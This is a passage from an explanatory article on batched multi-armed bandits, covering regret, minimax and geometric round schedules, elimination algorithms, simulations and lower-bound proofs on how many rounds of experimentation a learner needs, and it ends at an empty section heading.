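# How many rounds of experiment any learner needs: lower limits from batched bandits

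## What is a batched bandit, and what counts as a cycle?

A batched bandit is a mathematical model of learning by experiment. A learner has several options and does not know which is best. The learner runs many trials at once, sees the results together, and only then designs the next set. The model comes from the theory of multi-armed bandits, in which the learner ordinarily adapts after every trial. Researchers use the batched version to work out how much a learner loses by adapting less often, and how few sets of trials it needs to lose almost nothing.

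Clinical trials are the standard example. *Effect of risk-reduction counseling with rapid HIV testing* (Metsch, Feaster and colleagues, 2013) reports on Project AWARE, a trial of 5,012 patients at nine American clinics for sexually transmitted diseases. Some patients received a rapid HIV test with counselling about risk, and the others received the same test with information only. The outcome was whether the patient caught a sexually transmitted infection within six months. Using one patient's result to choose the next patient's treatment would have meant waiting six months between patients. So the clinics enrolled everyone between April and December 2010, waited, and then compared the groups. They found new infections in 12.3% of the counselled patients and 11.1% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

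*Batched Bandit Problems* (Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues, 2016) uses this trial to show how much the schedule affects a study's length. UCB2, a well-known bandit algorithm, would divide such a study into as many as 56 successive groups of patients. At six months per group, the study would take up to 28 years. A schedule designed to use few groups would need only three and finish in 1.5 years.

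### The model

Each option is an *arm*. AWARE had two, and in general there are K. Every trial of an arm returns a *reward*, a number such as 1 if the patient stays free of infection and 0 otherwise. Each arm's rewards vary by chance around a fixed mean that the learner doesn't know. The *gap*, written Δ, is the difference in mean reward between the best arm and another arm. If the infection rates observed in AWARE were the true rates, the gap would be about 0.011, or one extra infection for every ninety patients.

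The *horizon*, T, is the total number of trials over the whole process. Perchet and colleagues describe an informal sequence of a pilot, a full trial and then diffusion to everyone who may benefit. Patients in all three stages count equally towards T, including those treated after the full trial.

The learner divides the horizon of T trials into M *rounds*. A round is a set of trials that the learner fixes before seeing any of their results, and its *width* is the number of trials in it. Choices in the fourth round may depend on everything observed in the first three, but not on results from the fourth. Most papers call such a set a batch, and several use "round" for a single trial. *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (Esfandiari, Karbasi and colleagues, 2019) describes the two extremes. The model is the ordinary sequential bandit when M = T, because every round contains one trial. With M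 = 1, the learner commits to every choice in advance and cannot learn.

The *grid* is the schedule of points at which rounds end. The learner fixes a static grid before the first trial. With an adaptive grid, the learner sets the boundaries based on earlier results, for example by making the second round of a drug trial larger because the first was inconclusive. An adaptive grid gives the learner more power, since the learner can still choose to ignore those results. So a method is more impressive if it works on a static grid, and an impossibility result is stronger if it also covers adaptive grids. *Few Batches or Little Memory, But Not Both* (2026) gives both a method that works on a static grid and an impossibility result that covers adaptive grids.

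Sometimes the learner does not control the grid. For example, a study may release its data only at irregular interim reviews scheduled by someone else. *Adversarially Batched Online Learning* (Qiao and Wu, 2026) analyses this case. It grades a schedule by the largest ratio of a round's width to the number of trials completed before that round. A high ratio means that the learner must commit to a long round based on little evidence.

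A *cycle* is one round carried out in practice, in which someone designs the trials, runs them, waits for the results and analyses them. Each round corresponds to one cycle, but no later round can use the results of the final one, so a learner with M rounds has only M − 1 chances to change course. A two-round policy is therefore one experiment followed by a roll-out. The number of rounds doesn't determine how long each cycle takes. The figures of 28 years and 1.5 years are based on six months per round, which is the delay before the outcome. Enrolment in AWARE took most of a year before the last patient's six months began, so that cycle lasted more than a year.

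### Regret, and how well a fully adaptive learner can do

Bandit theory scores a learner by *regret*, the total reward lost by not having used the best arm in every trial:

R_T = Σ (μ_best − μ_used), summed over all T trials,

where μ_best is the mean reward of the best arm and μ_used the mean of the arm the learner used in that trial. Papers usually report the expected value, averaged over the luck of the draw. Because the formula contains means, a patient who does badly on the better treatment adds nothing to regret, and one who recovers on the worse treatment still adds Δ. With two arms, regret is simply Δ times the expected number of trials spent on the inferior arm.

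A learner has 10,000 patients to treat in two rounds and two treatments, one that cures 60% of patients and one that cures 50%. In the first round, half the patients get each treatment. In the second, all the remaining patients get whichever treatment did better. The table gives the expected loss in cures for three first-round sizes, calculated with the normal approximation.

| Patients in first round | Cures lost in first round | Chance of choosing the worse treatment | Expected cures lost afterwards | Total |
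|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 16% | 155 | 160 |
| 400 | 20 | 2% | 21 | 41 |
| 2,000 | 100 | under 0.001% | under 1 | 100 |

A narrow first round loses few cures but often gives the wrong answer, while a wide one loses a hundred cures on a question that 400 patients would nearly have settled. The best width depends on the gap, which the learner does not know. Perchet and colleagues observe that if the gap were known, two rounds would be enough for regret of the best possible order, so the need for further rounds comes from not knowing it.

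The natural way to judge whether a learner has enough rounds is to compare it with one that adapts after every trial. Theorists measure that second learner's performance in two ways.

*Gap-dependent regret* takes the gaps of the particular problem as given. The central result, from Lai and Robbins in 1985, is that even a rule with the best possible regret must sample each inferior arm at least about log(T)/KL times when T is large, according to *On Lai's Upper Confidence Bound in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024). KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much a single observation helps, on average, to tell two distributions apart. For normally distributed rewards with variance 1, it equals Δ²/2. Each inferior arm therefore needs at least about 2 log(T)/Δ² trials, and each trial adds Δ to the regret, so the arm contributes regret of order (log T)/Δ. Halving the gap quadruples the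 trials needed and doubles the regret. The standard UCB ("upper confidence bound") method reaches this order by always trying the arm with the highest plausible mean given the data so far.

*Minimax regret* is the smallest regret that a learner can guarantee on the hardest problem in a class. For K arms and T trials, it is of order √(KT). To see why, take two arms and 10,000 trials, and ignore constants and logarithms. Detecting a gap of Δ takes about 1/Δ² trials. If the gap is 0.1, the learner detects it within about 100 trials and loses about 10. If the gap is 0.001, detection would take a million trials, so the learner never finds it, but using the wrong arm throughout also loses only 10. The worst case is a gap of about 0.01, which takes all 10,000 trials to detect and loses about 100, the square root of the number of trials. With K arms sharing the trials, the hardest gap grows to about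 √(K/T) and the loss to about √(KT). *Learning the distribution with largest mean* (2017) shows that every strategy has regret of at least √(KT)/20 on some problem. In the example, that is about 7 lost rewards, which is far below the rough estimate of 100 but proportional to the same square root.

Slivkins's textbook, *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), explains that the minimax limit of √(KT) guarantees high regret on at least one problem, whereas the gap-dependent logarithmic limit applies to every problem. The logarithmic limit therefore has to assume that the algorithm is at least somewhat good in general. Otherwise a learner who always plays arm 1 would be a counterexample, since it has zero regret whenever arm 1 is best. Matching the minimax limit takes on the order of log log T rounds, while matching the gap-dependent limit takes roughly log T.

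### Upper bounds, lower bounds and the notation for both

A statement that a quantity is "of order" g(T) ignores constant factors. We write that f(T) is O(g(T)) if, for some constant C, f(T) is at most C times g(T) for every T. It is Ω(g(T)) if f(T) is at least some positive constant times g(T), and Θ(g(T)) if both hold. A tilde over the letter means that logarithmic factors are ignored too. For example, regret of 5√T and regret of 500√T are both Θ(√T). Ignoring constants does little harm when a quantity grows quickly, but the number of rounds often grows so slowly that the constant can matter more than the growth. Anyone who wants an actual number has to find the constant in the proofs.

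An upper bound on regret limits how much one particular method can lose with a given number of rounds. If that limit meets the target, that many rounds are enough, but fewer might also be enough. A lower bound applies to every method, including those nobody has thought of. If every learner with M rounds must lose more than the target allows on some problem, then M rounds are too few.

The *round complexity* of a problem is the smallest number of rounds that reaches a stated level of performance. Esfandiari and colleagues give an algorithm that attains the gap-dependent benchmark with O(log T) rounds. Other researchers proved that Ω(log T / log log T) rounds are necessary, so no algorithm can attain it in, say, five rounds at every horizon. Together, the two theorems place the round complexity within a narrow range but don't determine it exactly.

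### What the model restricts and what it leaves free

A batched bandit limits the number of rounds. The widths of the rounds must add up to T, but no single round has a maximum width, so a learner may put nine tenths of all trials into one. A laboratory with limited equipment or a hospital with limited beds also has a cap on the width of each round, which the basic model omits. Such a cap can increase the number of rounds needed but never reduce it.

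The model also doesn't limit how much a learner can compute. A policy is any rule that turns past observations into the next choice. The lower bounds depend on how much information the completed trials contain, so they hold for all such rules, whether the learner is a careful human team or a machine with unlimited computing power, perfect statistics and instant analysis.

A minimax lower limit applies to a learner who must do well on every problem in a class. Someone who already knows that the gap is large, or that most of the arms are hopeless, only has to do well on a smaller class. The basic model assumes no such knowledge. It also assumes that the list of arms is complete from the start, that trials of one arm reveal nothing about another, and that the means do not drift. The learner does have the advantage of knowing T and M in advance, which real experimenters often do not.

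### Where the model came from

Somerville in 1954 and Maurice in 1957 studied the two-round problem before it was called a batched bandit. In their trials, a first group of patients is divided evenly between two treatments, and everyone else then gets one of them. According to Perchet and colleagues, they proved that this design has regret of order T^(2/3), whatever the gap between the treatments. For T = 10,000, T^(2/3) is about 460, while √T is 100. Earlier writers had assumed a fixed cost per observation. In a 1959 paper, Maurice instead set the cost of sampling equal to the loss from giving half the sample the worse treatment, which is essentially regret. Colton introduced a Bayesian approach in the 1960s, starting from prior beliefs about the treatments. Most of the work that followed stayed with two or three rounds and typically recommended a first round of order √T patients.

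The extension to any number of rounds came partly by accident. In *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries*, Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir (2013) studied learners who pay a fee each time they change arms, as an investor pays commission on a trade. To limit switching, they adapted earlier work on reserve prices in auctions and gave, in an appendix, a strategy for stable rewards that takes only O(log log T) stages. Because the plan within each stage is fixed in advance, the stages can serve as rounds. Perchet and colleagues then studied the number of rounds directly, and proved upper and lower bounds for two arms that match up to logarithmic factors. Gao and colleagues extended the analysis to K arms in *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (2019), with separate lower bounds for static and adaptive grids.

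## How can a few rounds nearly match learning one trial at a time?

If one option is much better than another, the difference shows up within a few trials, so the learner needs an early chance to act on it. The decision can wait when the options are close, because choosing the worse one loses little per trial. A learner with few rounds can therefore put few trials in the first round and many more in later ones, and lose little by being unable to react within a round.

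### Explore, eliminate, commit

For two arms, Perchet and colleagues use a procedure called *explore-then-commit*:

1. In the first round, the learner gives each arm half of the trials.
2. When the results arrive, the learner puts a margin of 2√(2 log(T/s)/s) on either side of each arm's average, where s is the number of trials each arm has had. If the two ranges do not overlap, the learner commits to the better arm for all remaining trials.
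3. If they do overlap, the learner divides the next round evenly as well, and then repeats the comparison with all the data so far.
4. Before the last round, the learner abandons the test and picks the arm with the higher average, however small its lead.

Perchet and colleagues call the last step "go for broke", since exploring in the final round would be pointless. After t trials, the chance of picking the wrong arm in this step is at most exp(−tΔ²/16).

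A learner needs a larger lead to commit to an arm early, when it has little data and almost the whole horizon remains. A wrong commitment loses Δ on every remaining trial, whereas waiting requires only one more evenly divided round. With a horizon of 1,000,000, one arm must lead by 0.54 after about 800 trials of each, but by only 0.06 after about 31,500 trials of each.

For more than two arms, Gao and colleagues introduce *batched successive elimination*, or BaSE, in *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem*. All K arms start out active. In every round except the last, the learner divides the trials evenly among the active arms. At the end of the round, the learner drops each arm whose average is below the leader's by at least

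√(γ log(TK)/τ),

where τ is the number of trials that each active arm has had so far, and γ is a constant that sets how cautious the learner is. In the last round, the active arm with the highest average gets every trial. Each elimination leaves more trials for the remaining arms, so evidence about the close contenders builds up faster.

The proof for BaSE assumes that γ is at least 12. Then, with probability at least 1 − 2/(TK), the best arm survives to the end and each inferior arm drops out at the first round boundary by which it has had 4γ log(TK)/Δ² trials, if there is such a boundary before the last round. The rest of the analysis is about where to put the boundaries.

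### The minimax grid

Let t_m be the number of trials completed by the end of round m. Take two arms, and ignore constants and logarithms. After t trials, the learner can detect any gap larger than about 1/√t. So if an inferior arm is still active at the start of round m, its gap is at most 1/√t_(m−1). The learner cannot drop it before the end of round m, and by then it has cost at most

t_m × 1/√t_(m−1).

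Suppose the learner wants to keep this loss below some level a, whatever the gap turns out to be. A round that ends before the loss could reach a is shorter than it needs to be, which wastes some of a limited supply of rounds. A round that ends later exceeds the limit. Each boundary should therefore fall where the possible loss equals a:

t_m = a√t_(m−1).

The learner has no evidence before the first round. If gaps can be as large as 1, that round can lose as much as its own width, so t_1 = a. Repeating the rule gives t_2 = a^(3/2), t_3 = a^(7/4) and in general t_m = a^(2−2^(1−m)). The last round has to end at T, which determines a:

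a = T^(1/(2−2^(1−M))).

This is the *minimax grid*, and a is both the length of its first round and the order of its worst-case regret. The table shows how the exponent falls towards 1/2 as M grows and where the rounds end for a horizon of one million.

| Rounds (M) | Worst-case regret, ignoring constants and logarithms | Rounds end near, for T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | T | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | T^(2/3) | 10,000; 1,000,000 |
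| 3 | T^(4/7) | 2,680; 139,000; 1,000,000 |
| 4 | T^(8/15) | 1,585; 63,100; 398,000; 1,000,000 |
| 5 | T^(16/31) | 1,250; 44,200; 263,000; 640,000; 1,000,000 |

With four rounds, the first can lose up to 1,585. An inferior arm that survives it has a gap of at most 1/√1,585, or about 0.025. Using that arm until trial 63,100 loses at most 0.025 × 63,100, again about 1,585. An arm that survives the second round has a gap of at most 0.004 and could be used until trial 398,000, with the same maximum loss. An arm that survives the third has a gap of at most about 0.0016, and using it for all one million trials would also lose about 1,585. A fully adaptive learner's worst case on the same scale is √T, or 1,000. The learner does no exploring in the final round, which contains 60% of the trials.

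With K arms sharing the trials, the worst-case regret becomes √K × a, again up to logarithms.

To see why so few rounds are enough, write the exponent as

1/(2−2^(1−M)) = 1/2 + 1/(2(2^M − 1)).

The second term is the penalty for having only M rounds. It equals 1/2 for one round, then 1/6, 1/14, 1/30 and 1/62, so every extra round more than halves it. Because it is an exponent of T, it stops mattering once it is about as small as 1/log T. That happens when 2^M is about log T, so M is about log log T. With logarithms to base 2, squaring T adds one round, because log log T rises by one, for example from 4.3 for a million trials to 5.3 for a million million.

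Two papers prove that on the order of log log T rounds also suffice in harder problems, each for its own benchmark. In *Batched Kernelized Bandits* (2026), the options form a continuous space over which the reward varies smoothly. In *The Adaptivity Barrier in Batched Nonparametric Bandits* (2025), the best arm depends on the characteristics of each case.

This derivation ignores large constants. It assumes that the learner can detect a gap of 0.025 after the first of four rounds, but the explore-then-commit test needs a lead of 0.54 at that point, about twenty times as much. The formal guarantee from Perchet and colleagues also requires 2^M to be at most log(2T)/6, which for four rounds means more than 10^41 trials. The theorem for BaSE has no such condition, but it contains an unspecified constant. So the theorems show how regret grows with T and M, but the evidence for practical horizons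 comes mainly from simulations.

### The geometric grid

The minimax grid protects against the worst gap and can do poorly on easy problems. Suppose the gap Δ is 0.5 and T is one million. A good sequential learner with normally distributed rewards loses roughly 2 log(T)/Δ, which is about 55. The first round of the four-round minimax grid assigns about 790 trials to the inferior arm, so the learner loses nearly 400 before seeing any result.

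A learner who wants to do well relative to the actual gap should use a *geometric grid*, in which each boundary is a fixed multiple b of the one before, so t_m = b^m. Since the last round ends at T, b = T^(1/M). With six rounds and a million trials, the boundaries fall at 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000.

Ruling out an arm with gap Δ takes about (log T)/Δ² trials. The ideal moment to drop it will usually fall inside a round, and the learner has to wait for the next boundary. On a geometric grid, that boundary comes at most b times later than the ideal moment. The regret is therefore at most about b times that of a fully adaptive learner, whatever the gap. For two arms, it is of order

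T^(1/M) × (log T)/Δ.

At T = 1,000,000, the penalty T^(1/M) is 1,000 with two rounds, 10 with six and 2 with twenty. When M equals the natural logarithm of T, about 14 here, the penalty is e ≈ 2.7 regardless of T, so matching the gap-dependent benchmark takes about log T rounds. Matching the minimax benchmark takes fewer rounds because it allows a loss of √T even on easy problems, where a sequential learner would lose far less.

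With only a few rounds, the learner has to choose which benchmark to aim for. Four geometric rounds end near trials 32, 1,000, 31,600 and 1,000,000. The learner makes its final commitment after the third round, which is too early for small gaps, so the worst-case regret is about 5,600, compared with 1,585 on the minimax grid. In general, Perchet and colleagues find that the geometric grid has a worst-case regret of order T^((M+1)/(2M)) for M rounds, up to logarithms. With two rounds this is T^(3/4), and the first round has about √T trials. The early Bayesian literature recommended this size, which suits large gaps better than small ones. With about log T rounds, the learner no longer has to choose, because the geometric grid meets both benchmarks.

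### Why equal rounds do badly

The obvious schedule divides the trials into M equal rounds. Perchet and colleagues call this the *arithmetic grid* and note that it is especially common in the literature on group sequential trials, in which researchers review the data at planned intervals. That literature focuses more on reaching a correct conclusion than on how many patients receive the worse treatment during the trial.

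If all rounds are the same length, the first is far too long. With a million trials and four rounds, the learner commits to 250,000 trials before seeing any results. If the gap is 0.1, half of those trials go to the inferior arm and the learner loses 12,500. On the four-round minimax grid, even the strict explore-then-commit test would almost certainly identify the better arm by trial 63,100, after a loss of about 3,200. The later equal rounds add little to what the learner knows. At the third boundary, after 750,000 trials, it has only half as much data again as at the second, which reduces the error in the averages by less than a fifth.

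With a fixed number of equal rounds, regret grows in proportion to T, because the first round is always the same fraction of the T trials. Shrinking the first round to √T trials would take √T equal rounds, or 1,000 rounds for a million trials.

Qiao and Wu measure this with α, the largest ratio of a round's width to the number of trials before it. Nothing precedes the first round, so its ratio is taken to be its whole width. They prove that regret over T trials with N arms is at most about √(αTN), even if someone else sets the schedule. Ignoring constants, logarithms and the number of arms, four equal rounds have an α of 250,000 and a bound of 500,000, while four geometric rounds have an α of about 32 and a bound of 5,600. The bound for geometric rounds agrees with the worst case found above.

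Their method is BaSE with one change. If the imposed rounds are very short, the learner merges consecutive ones until the merged round is at least twice as wide as the one before, and only then eliminates arms. An irregular schedule therefore adds little regret as long as no round is much wider than everything before it. The bound is loose for the minimax grid. With four rounds, the grid's first round gives an α of 1,585, which would allow regret of about 40,000. But a long first round can add no more regret than its own width, so a high ratio adds much less regret at the start than near the end.

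### Letting the data set the widths

BaSE as described uses a static grid, so the next round keeps its planned number of trials even after the learner drops some arms. Each remaining arm, including the inferior ones, then gets more trials. The guarantee on a geometric grid reflects this, since it is proportional to K divided by the smallest gap, as if every inferior arm were as hard to rule out as the hardest one.

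Esfandiari and colleagues instead fix the number of trials per arm. In round i, each active arm gets about q^i trials, where q = T^(1/M), so the round narrows as arms drop out. They prove that regret is at most

9 T^(1/M) ln(2KTM) × Σ 1/Δ_i,

where the sum runs over the inferior arms. The penalty T^(1/M) is the same as before, but each arm now counts according to its own gap, and a factor of log K disappears. In their example, the best arm has mean 1, one rival has mean 1 − 1/K and all the others have mean 0. With 100 arms, K divided by the smallest gap is 10,000, while the sum is only 198.

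Qiao and Wu constructed a hard case that suggests why the learner needs to control the widths to get this improvement. Suppose there are 100 arms and someone else has fixed the rounds at 100, 10,000 and 1,000,000 trials. Two arms are nearly tied, with a gap of about 0.1, and the others are clearly worse. The first round allows about one trial per arm, which is too few to find the leading pair. The learner therefore has to spread the second round over many arms, so each of the leading two gets only about a hundred trials, too few to tell them apart reliably. The learner then enters the last round with a substantial chance of choosing the wrong one and losing reward of order 100,000. A learner who could set the widths would first give every arm about a hundred trials, then run a modest second round on the two leaders. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this would lose about 10,000.

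Qiao and Wu prove that on an imposed schedule the penalty relative to Σ 1/Δ_i is at most about α² and reaches α^(3/2) in cases like this one, so the worst case lies between the two.

### When the horizon is unknown

The grids above all depend on T. A learner who doesn't know T can guess a horizon, run the method for that long, and restart with a larger guess. This works for the geometric grid, but *Batched Thompson Sampling* (Kalkanlı and Özgür, 2021) points out that it fails for the minimax grid. The restarts alone use about log T rounds if each guess is a fixed multiple of the previous one, and regret rises well above √T if the guesses grow much faster.

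They therefore start from Thompson sampling, a 1933 method in which the learner chooses each arm with the probability that it is the best, given the data so far. In the batched version, these probabilities stay fixed within a round. The learner divides the trials into stretches, ending each one once a second arm has been tried. For each arm, it counts the stretches that include that arm. A round ends when one arm's count reaches a set multiple, such as double, of its value at the start of the round.

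Without knowing T, this single policy achieves gap-dependent regret of order log T and minimax regret of order √(KT log T). It never uses more than about K log T rounds, and on a fixed problem it uses an average of order K log log T. The average is this low because every stretch contains two different arms, so at least one trial goes to an inferior arm. The learner makes only about (log T)/Δ² such trials for each inferior arm over the whole horizon, which limits the number of stretches. Since the counts have to grow by a fixed multiple, the number of rounds is roughly the logarithm of that limit. As the learner becomes more confident, it tries inferior arms less often, and a single stretch can last for thousands of trials.

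Unlike the log log T for the minimax grid, this one is an average over random outcomes and treats the gap Δ as fixed while T grows. The full expression is closer to log((log T)/Δ²) for each arm, which is of order log T again if the gap is about as small as 1/√T. The penalty also returns when the number of rounds is fixed at M. For two arms, *Batched Thompson Sampling for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) proves regret of order T^(1/M) (log T)/Δ, as on the geometric grid.

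### A fixed problem and an ever longer horizon

If the problem stays the same while T grows without limit, a constant number of rounds can be enough to meet even a stricter benchmark that includes the constant in front of log T. Explore-then-commit fails this benchmark. *Double Explore-then-Commit* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2020) cites a proof that, if the gap is unknown, a learner who explores once and then commits loses at least twice as much as the best possible learner, whose loss is 2 log(T)/Δ.

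Exploring a second time removes the factor of two. The learner first makes a provisional choice and uses that arm for a long stretch, which loses little reward if the choice was right and gives a precise estimate of the arm's mean. It then returns to the rejected arm and tests it against this estimate, so only one of the two means is still uncertain. With two arms, a batched version of this method needs only a constant number of rounds as T grows.

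Ren, Jin and Xu (2024), in *Optimal Batched Linear Bandits*, show how much the number of rounds needed depends on the benchmark. They study arms whose rewards depend linearly on known features. The first round of their algorithm gives rough estimates of the gaps, which the learner uses to decide how many trials each arm needs in the second round. After the second round, the learner checks whether the combined evidence is conclusive. If it is, the third round uses only the best arm. If not, the learner eliminates arms over further rounds.

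Three rounds are enough on a fixed problem as T goes to infinity. At a finite horizon, the same algorithm needs on the order of log log T rounds for minimax regret and, with a different setting, up to order log T rounds for gap-dependent regret. Fewer rounds are enough in the limit because the gap stays fixed while the horizon grows, so eventually even a first round that uses a tiny fraction of the trials measures the gap well. An experimenter who doesn't know the gap can't tell whether the horizon is long enough for three rounds to work.

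### What happens in simulations

In *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem*, Gao and colleagues tested BaSE by default with three rounds, 50,000 trials and three arms, one with a mean reward of 0.6 and two with 0.5. They also varied the number of rounds, arms and trials. They compared the minimax, geometric and arithmetic grids with UCB1, a standard method that adapts after every trial. The minimax grid usually had the lowest regret of the three grids, and about four rounds were enough to come close to UCB1.

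For four rounds and 50,000 trials, the minimax grid formula ends the rounds near trials 320, 5,700, 24,300 and 50,000. By the end of the second round, each arm has had about 1,900 trials, and BaSE drops any arm that trails the leader by more than 0.08. The true gap is 0.1, so in most runs BaSE will have dropped an inferior arm by then, with almost 90% of the trials left.

This result depends on a less cautious test than the one in the proof. The simulations set γ to 1, while the proof requires at least 12. At γ = 12, the proof guarantees elimination only after about 57,000 trials of each arm, which is more than the whole horizon.

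Gao and colleagues also found that, with two arms, BaSE had lower regret than explore-then-commit. The choice of γ probably accounts for much of the difference. After 1,000 trials of each arm, explore-then-commit requires a lead of about 0.35, while BaSE with γ = 1 requires 0.11.

Perchet and colleagues compared their grids with UCB2, a method that also groups its trials but without a preset number of groups. They used two arms with means of 0.5 and 0.6, and gave each grid five rounds. They ran the simulation 100 times at each of many horizons, with four kinds of reward: normal, Bernoulli (success or failure), Poisson (counts) and Student's t, which produces occasional extreme values. With normal rewards and horizons between 10,000 and 40,000, the minimax grid had lower regret with five rounds than UCB2 had with roughly 50.

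Elsewhere UCB2 generally did better, except with Student's t rewards, where the batched methods were well ahead. The paper's explanation is that the average of a large round is close to normally distributed even when single rewards are not, so extreme values have less effect. The arithmetic grid behaved as the theory predicts. At long horizons the learner usually commits to an arm after the first of the five equal rounds. Half the trials in that round go to the inferior arm, so the average loss stays near 0.01 per trial however long the horizon becomes.

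Simulations by Kalkanlı and Özgür give a rough idea of how many rounds a learner needs when it doesn't know the horizon. They ran batched Thompson sampling for 100,000 trials with two and five arms, using Bernoulli and normal rewards, and averaged the results over 1,000 repetitions. It matched ordinary Thompson sampling with roughly 100 rounds. With a growth multiple barely larger than 1, so that each round contained a single stretch, the number of rounds fell as low as 15 in some settings but varied more from problem to problem. With a multiple of 2, the number of rounds was almost the same across reward distributions, and regret was slightly higher.

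Neither test of the minimax grid used the hardest problems. For two arms and horizons of 10,000 to 40,000, the hardest gap is between about 0.005 and 0.01, and for the three-arm experiment it is about 0.008. The tests used a gap of 0.1, which is at least ten times larger. The simulations show that four or five rounds can be enough when one arm is noticeably better, which is easier than the worst case the minimax grid is designed for.

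## Why can no learner manage with fewer rounds?

The minimax grid shows that about log log T rounds are enough. Proving that fewer are not enough means ruling out every possible learner. Perchet and colleagues do this for two arms by constructing pairs of problems that the learner can't tell apart in time. For any schedule of rounds, some gap between the arms' average rewards is too small to detect before one of the rounds begins, but large enough for the learner to lose a lot of reward by the time that round ends.

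### Two worlds that differ only in which arm is better

Suppose two arms give normally distributed rewards with variance 1, and their means differ by a fixed gap Δ. In world 1, arm 1 has mean Δ and arm 2 has mean 0. In world 2, the means are swapped. The learner may be told all of this, including Δ, but not which world it is in. Each choice of arm is therefore a guess about the world, and each wrong guess loses Δ in expected reward.

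Suppose the learner has t results when it chooses. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities of a particular set of results in world 1 and world 2. Whichever arm the learner picks after seeing those results, the choice is wrong in one of the two worlds, so it contributes at least the smaller of p₁ and p₂ to the chance of error. Adding over all possible results gives

(chance of error in world 1) + (chance of error in world 2) ≥ Σ min(p₁, p₂).

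The right-hand side is the overlap between the worlds. It equals 1 before the learner has any data and shrinks towards 0 as the data accumulate.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) limits how fast it can shrink. For a whole set of results, KL is the average of log(p₁/p₂) in world 1. Each trial adds Δ²/2, so t trials give tΔ²/2. A standard inequality then says that the overlap is at least ½ exp(−KL), which takes two steps to prove:

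1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the overlap is at least half the square of Σ √(p₁p₂).
2. That sum is the average, in world 1, of exp(−½ log(p₁/p₂)). The average of an exponential is never less than the exponential of the average, so the sum is at least exp(−½ KL), and its square is at least exp(−KL).

Averaged over the two worlds, the chance of choosing the wrong arm after t trials is therefore at least

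¼ exp(−tΔ²/2).

For a gap of 0.01 and 10,000 trials, this comes to 15%. The inequality is somewhat loose, since the best possible rule picks the wrong arm 31% of the time here.

### Every schedule has a bad round

Now consider a static grid in which round j ends at trial t_j. In every trial up to t_j, the learner has seen at most the t_(j−1) results from before round j. Each of those trials therefore has an expected loss of at least (Δ/4) exp(−t_(j−1)Δ²/2), averaged over the two worlds. There are t_j of them, so in at least one of the worlds

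regret ≥ (Δ/4) × t_j × exp(−t_(j−1)Δ²/2).

A larger gap loses more per trial but is easier to detect. The bound is highest at Δ = 1/√t_(j−1), where it becomes

regret ≥ 0.15 × t_j/√t_(j−1).

The learner has no results until the first round ends, so it cannot detect even a gap of 1, and its regret can be at least t_1/4.

These bounds apply to every round of the schedule, because the learner has to be ready for any gap. A learner who wants its worst-case regret to stay below 0.15a must keep t_1 below a and each ratio t_j/√t_(j−1) below a as well. The minimax grid with the same a sets all of these quantities equal to a. The learner's first boundary therefore comes before the grid's first, which forces its second to come before the grid's second, and so on up to

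t_M < a^(2−2^(1−M)).

But the last round has to end at T. If a = T^(1/(2−2^(1−M))), this says that t_M is less than T, which is a contradiction. So every static schedule with M rounds has worst-case regret of at least

0.15 × T^(1/(2−2^(1−M))).

The power of T is the same as in the minimax grid's guarantee, so no other static schedule can improve on that grid by more than constant and logarithmic factors.

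Suppose a learner has four rounds for a million trials and tries to keep every ratio to at most 1,000, which is √T. The rounds can end no later than about trials 1,000, 31,600, 178,000 and 422,000, which leaves more than half of the trials uncovered. Extending the last round to cover them raises its ratio to about 2,370. Ending the earlier rounds later would lower that ratio but raise another one. With a limit of 2,000 instead, three rounds can reach trial 598,000 and a fourth can cover the rest.

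In general, keeping a within a factor C of √T requires

2^M ≥ 1 + log T/(2 log C),

so M has to grow like log log T. This remains true if C is itself a power of log T, so a learner who tolerates extra logarithmic factors still needs on the order of log log T rounds.

The same calculation gives a minimum regret for a schedule the learner did not choose. With four geometric rounds for a million trials, the ratio for the last round is about 5,600, so every learner on this schedule has a worst-case regret of at least 850. Qiao and Wu extend the argument to many arms and to rewards between 0 and 1. They show that when the round that is longest relative to its past comes late in the schedule, no method can have a worst-case regret much below the √(αTN) that their method achieves.

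### More than two arms

With K arms, the learner has to divide its trials among more candidates, so larger gaps can go undetected. *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* uses K worlds to prove this. Arm 1 has mean Δ in all of them. In world 1, every other arm has mean 0. In each other world, a different one of those arms has mean 2Δ instead of 0, which makes it the best. A wrong choice loses at least Δ in every world.

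World 1 and world 5, for example, differ only in arm 5, so only trials of arm 5 help to tell them apart. After t trials, the K − 1 uncertain arms have had at most t/(K−1) trials each on average. Gao and colleagues deduce that the chance of choosing a wrong arm, averaged over the worlds, is at least

¼ exp(−2tΔ²/(K−1)).

After 10,000 trials on 101 arms, each arm has had about 100 trials on average, and a gap of 0.1 can go undetected. With two arms, the gap that can go undetected is 0.01.

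Setting Δ to about √(K/t_(j−1)) and repeating the induction gives a lower bound on worst-case regret of order √K × T^(1/(2−2^(1−M))). A fully adaptive learner's worst-case regret is also proportional to √K, so K cancels when the two are compared. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, a learner with a thousand arms therefore needs about as many rounds as a learner with two to come within a given factor of √(KT), if T is large enough.

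### Matching the gap-dependent benchmark

The two worlds also show why matching the gap-dependent benchmark takes more rounds. That benchmark is proportional to 1/Δ, so the relevant quantity is regret multiplied by Δ. With Δ = 1/√t_(j−1) as before,

Δ × regret ≥ 0.15 × t_j/t_(j−1).

The product of the first boundary t_1 and the ratios t_2/t_1, t_3/t_2 and so on up to T/t_(M−1) is T. There are M factors, so at least one of them is T^(1/M) or more. With three rounds and a million trials, either the first round has at least 100 trials or some later boundary is at least 100 times the one before. So for any static schedule, there is a gap Δ for which regret is at least of order T^(1/M)/Δ. With K arms, this lower bound is K times as large.

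A fully adaptive learner with two arms loses about (log T)/Δ. For a learner with M rounds to stay within a constant factor of that loss, T^(1/M) can't be much larger than log T, so M must be at least of order log T/log log T.

The known methods use slightly more rounds, about log T, because their upper bound on loss is log T times the lower bound. With log T/log log T rounds, the upper bound is (log T)²/Δ, while the lower bound is only (log T)/Δ.

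### Schedules that depend on the data

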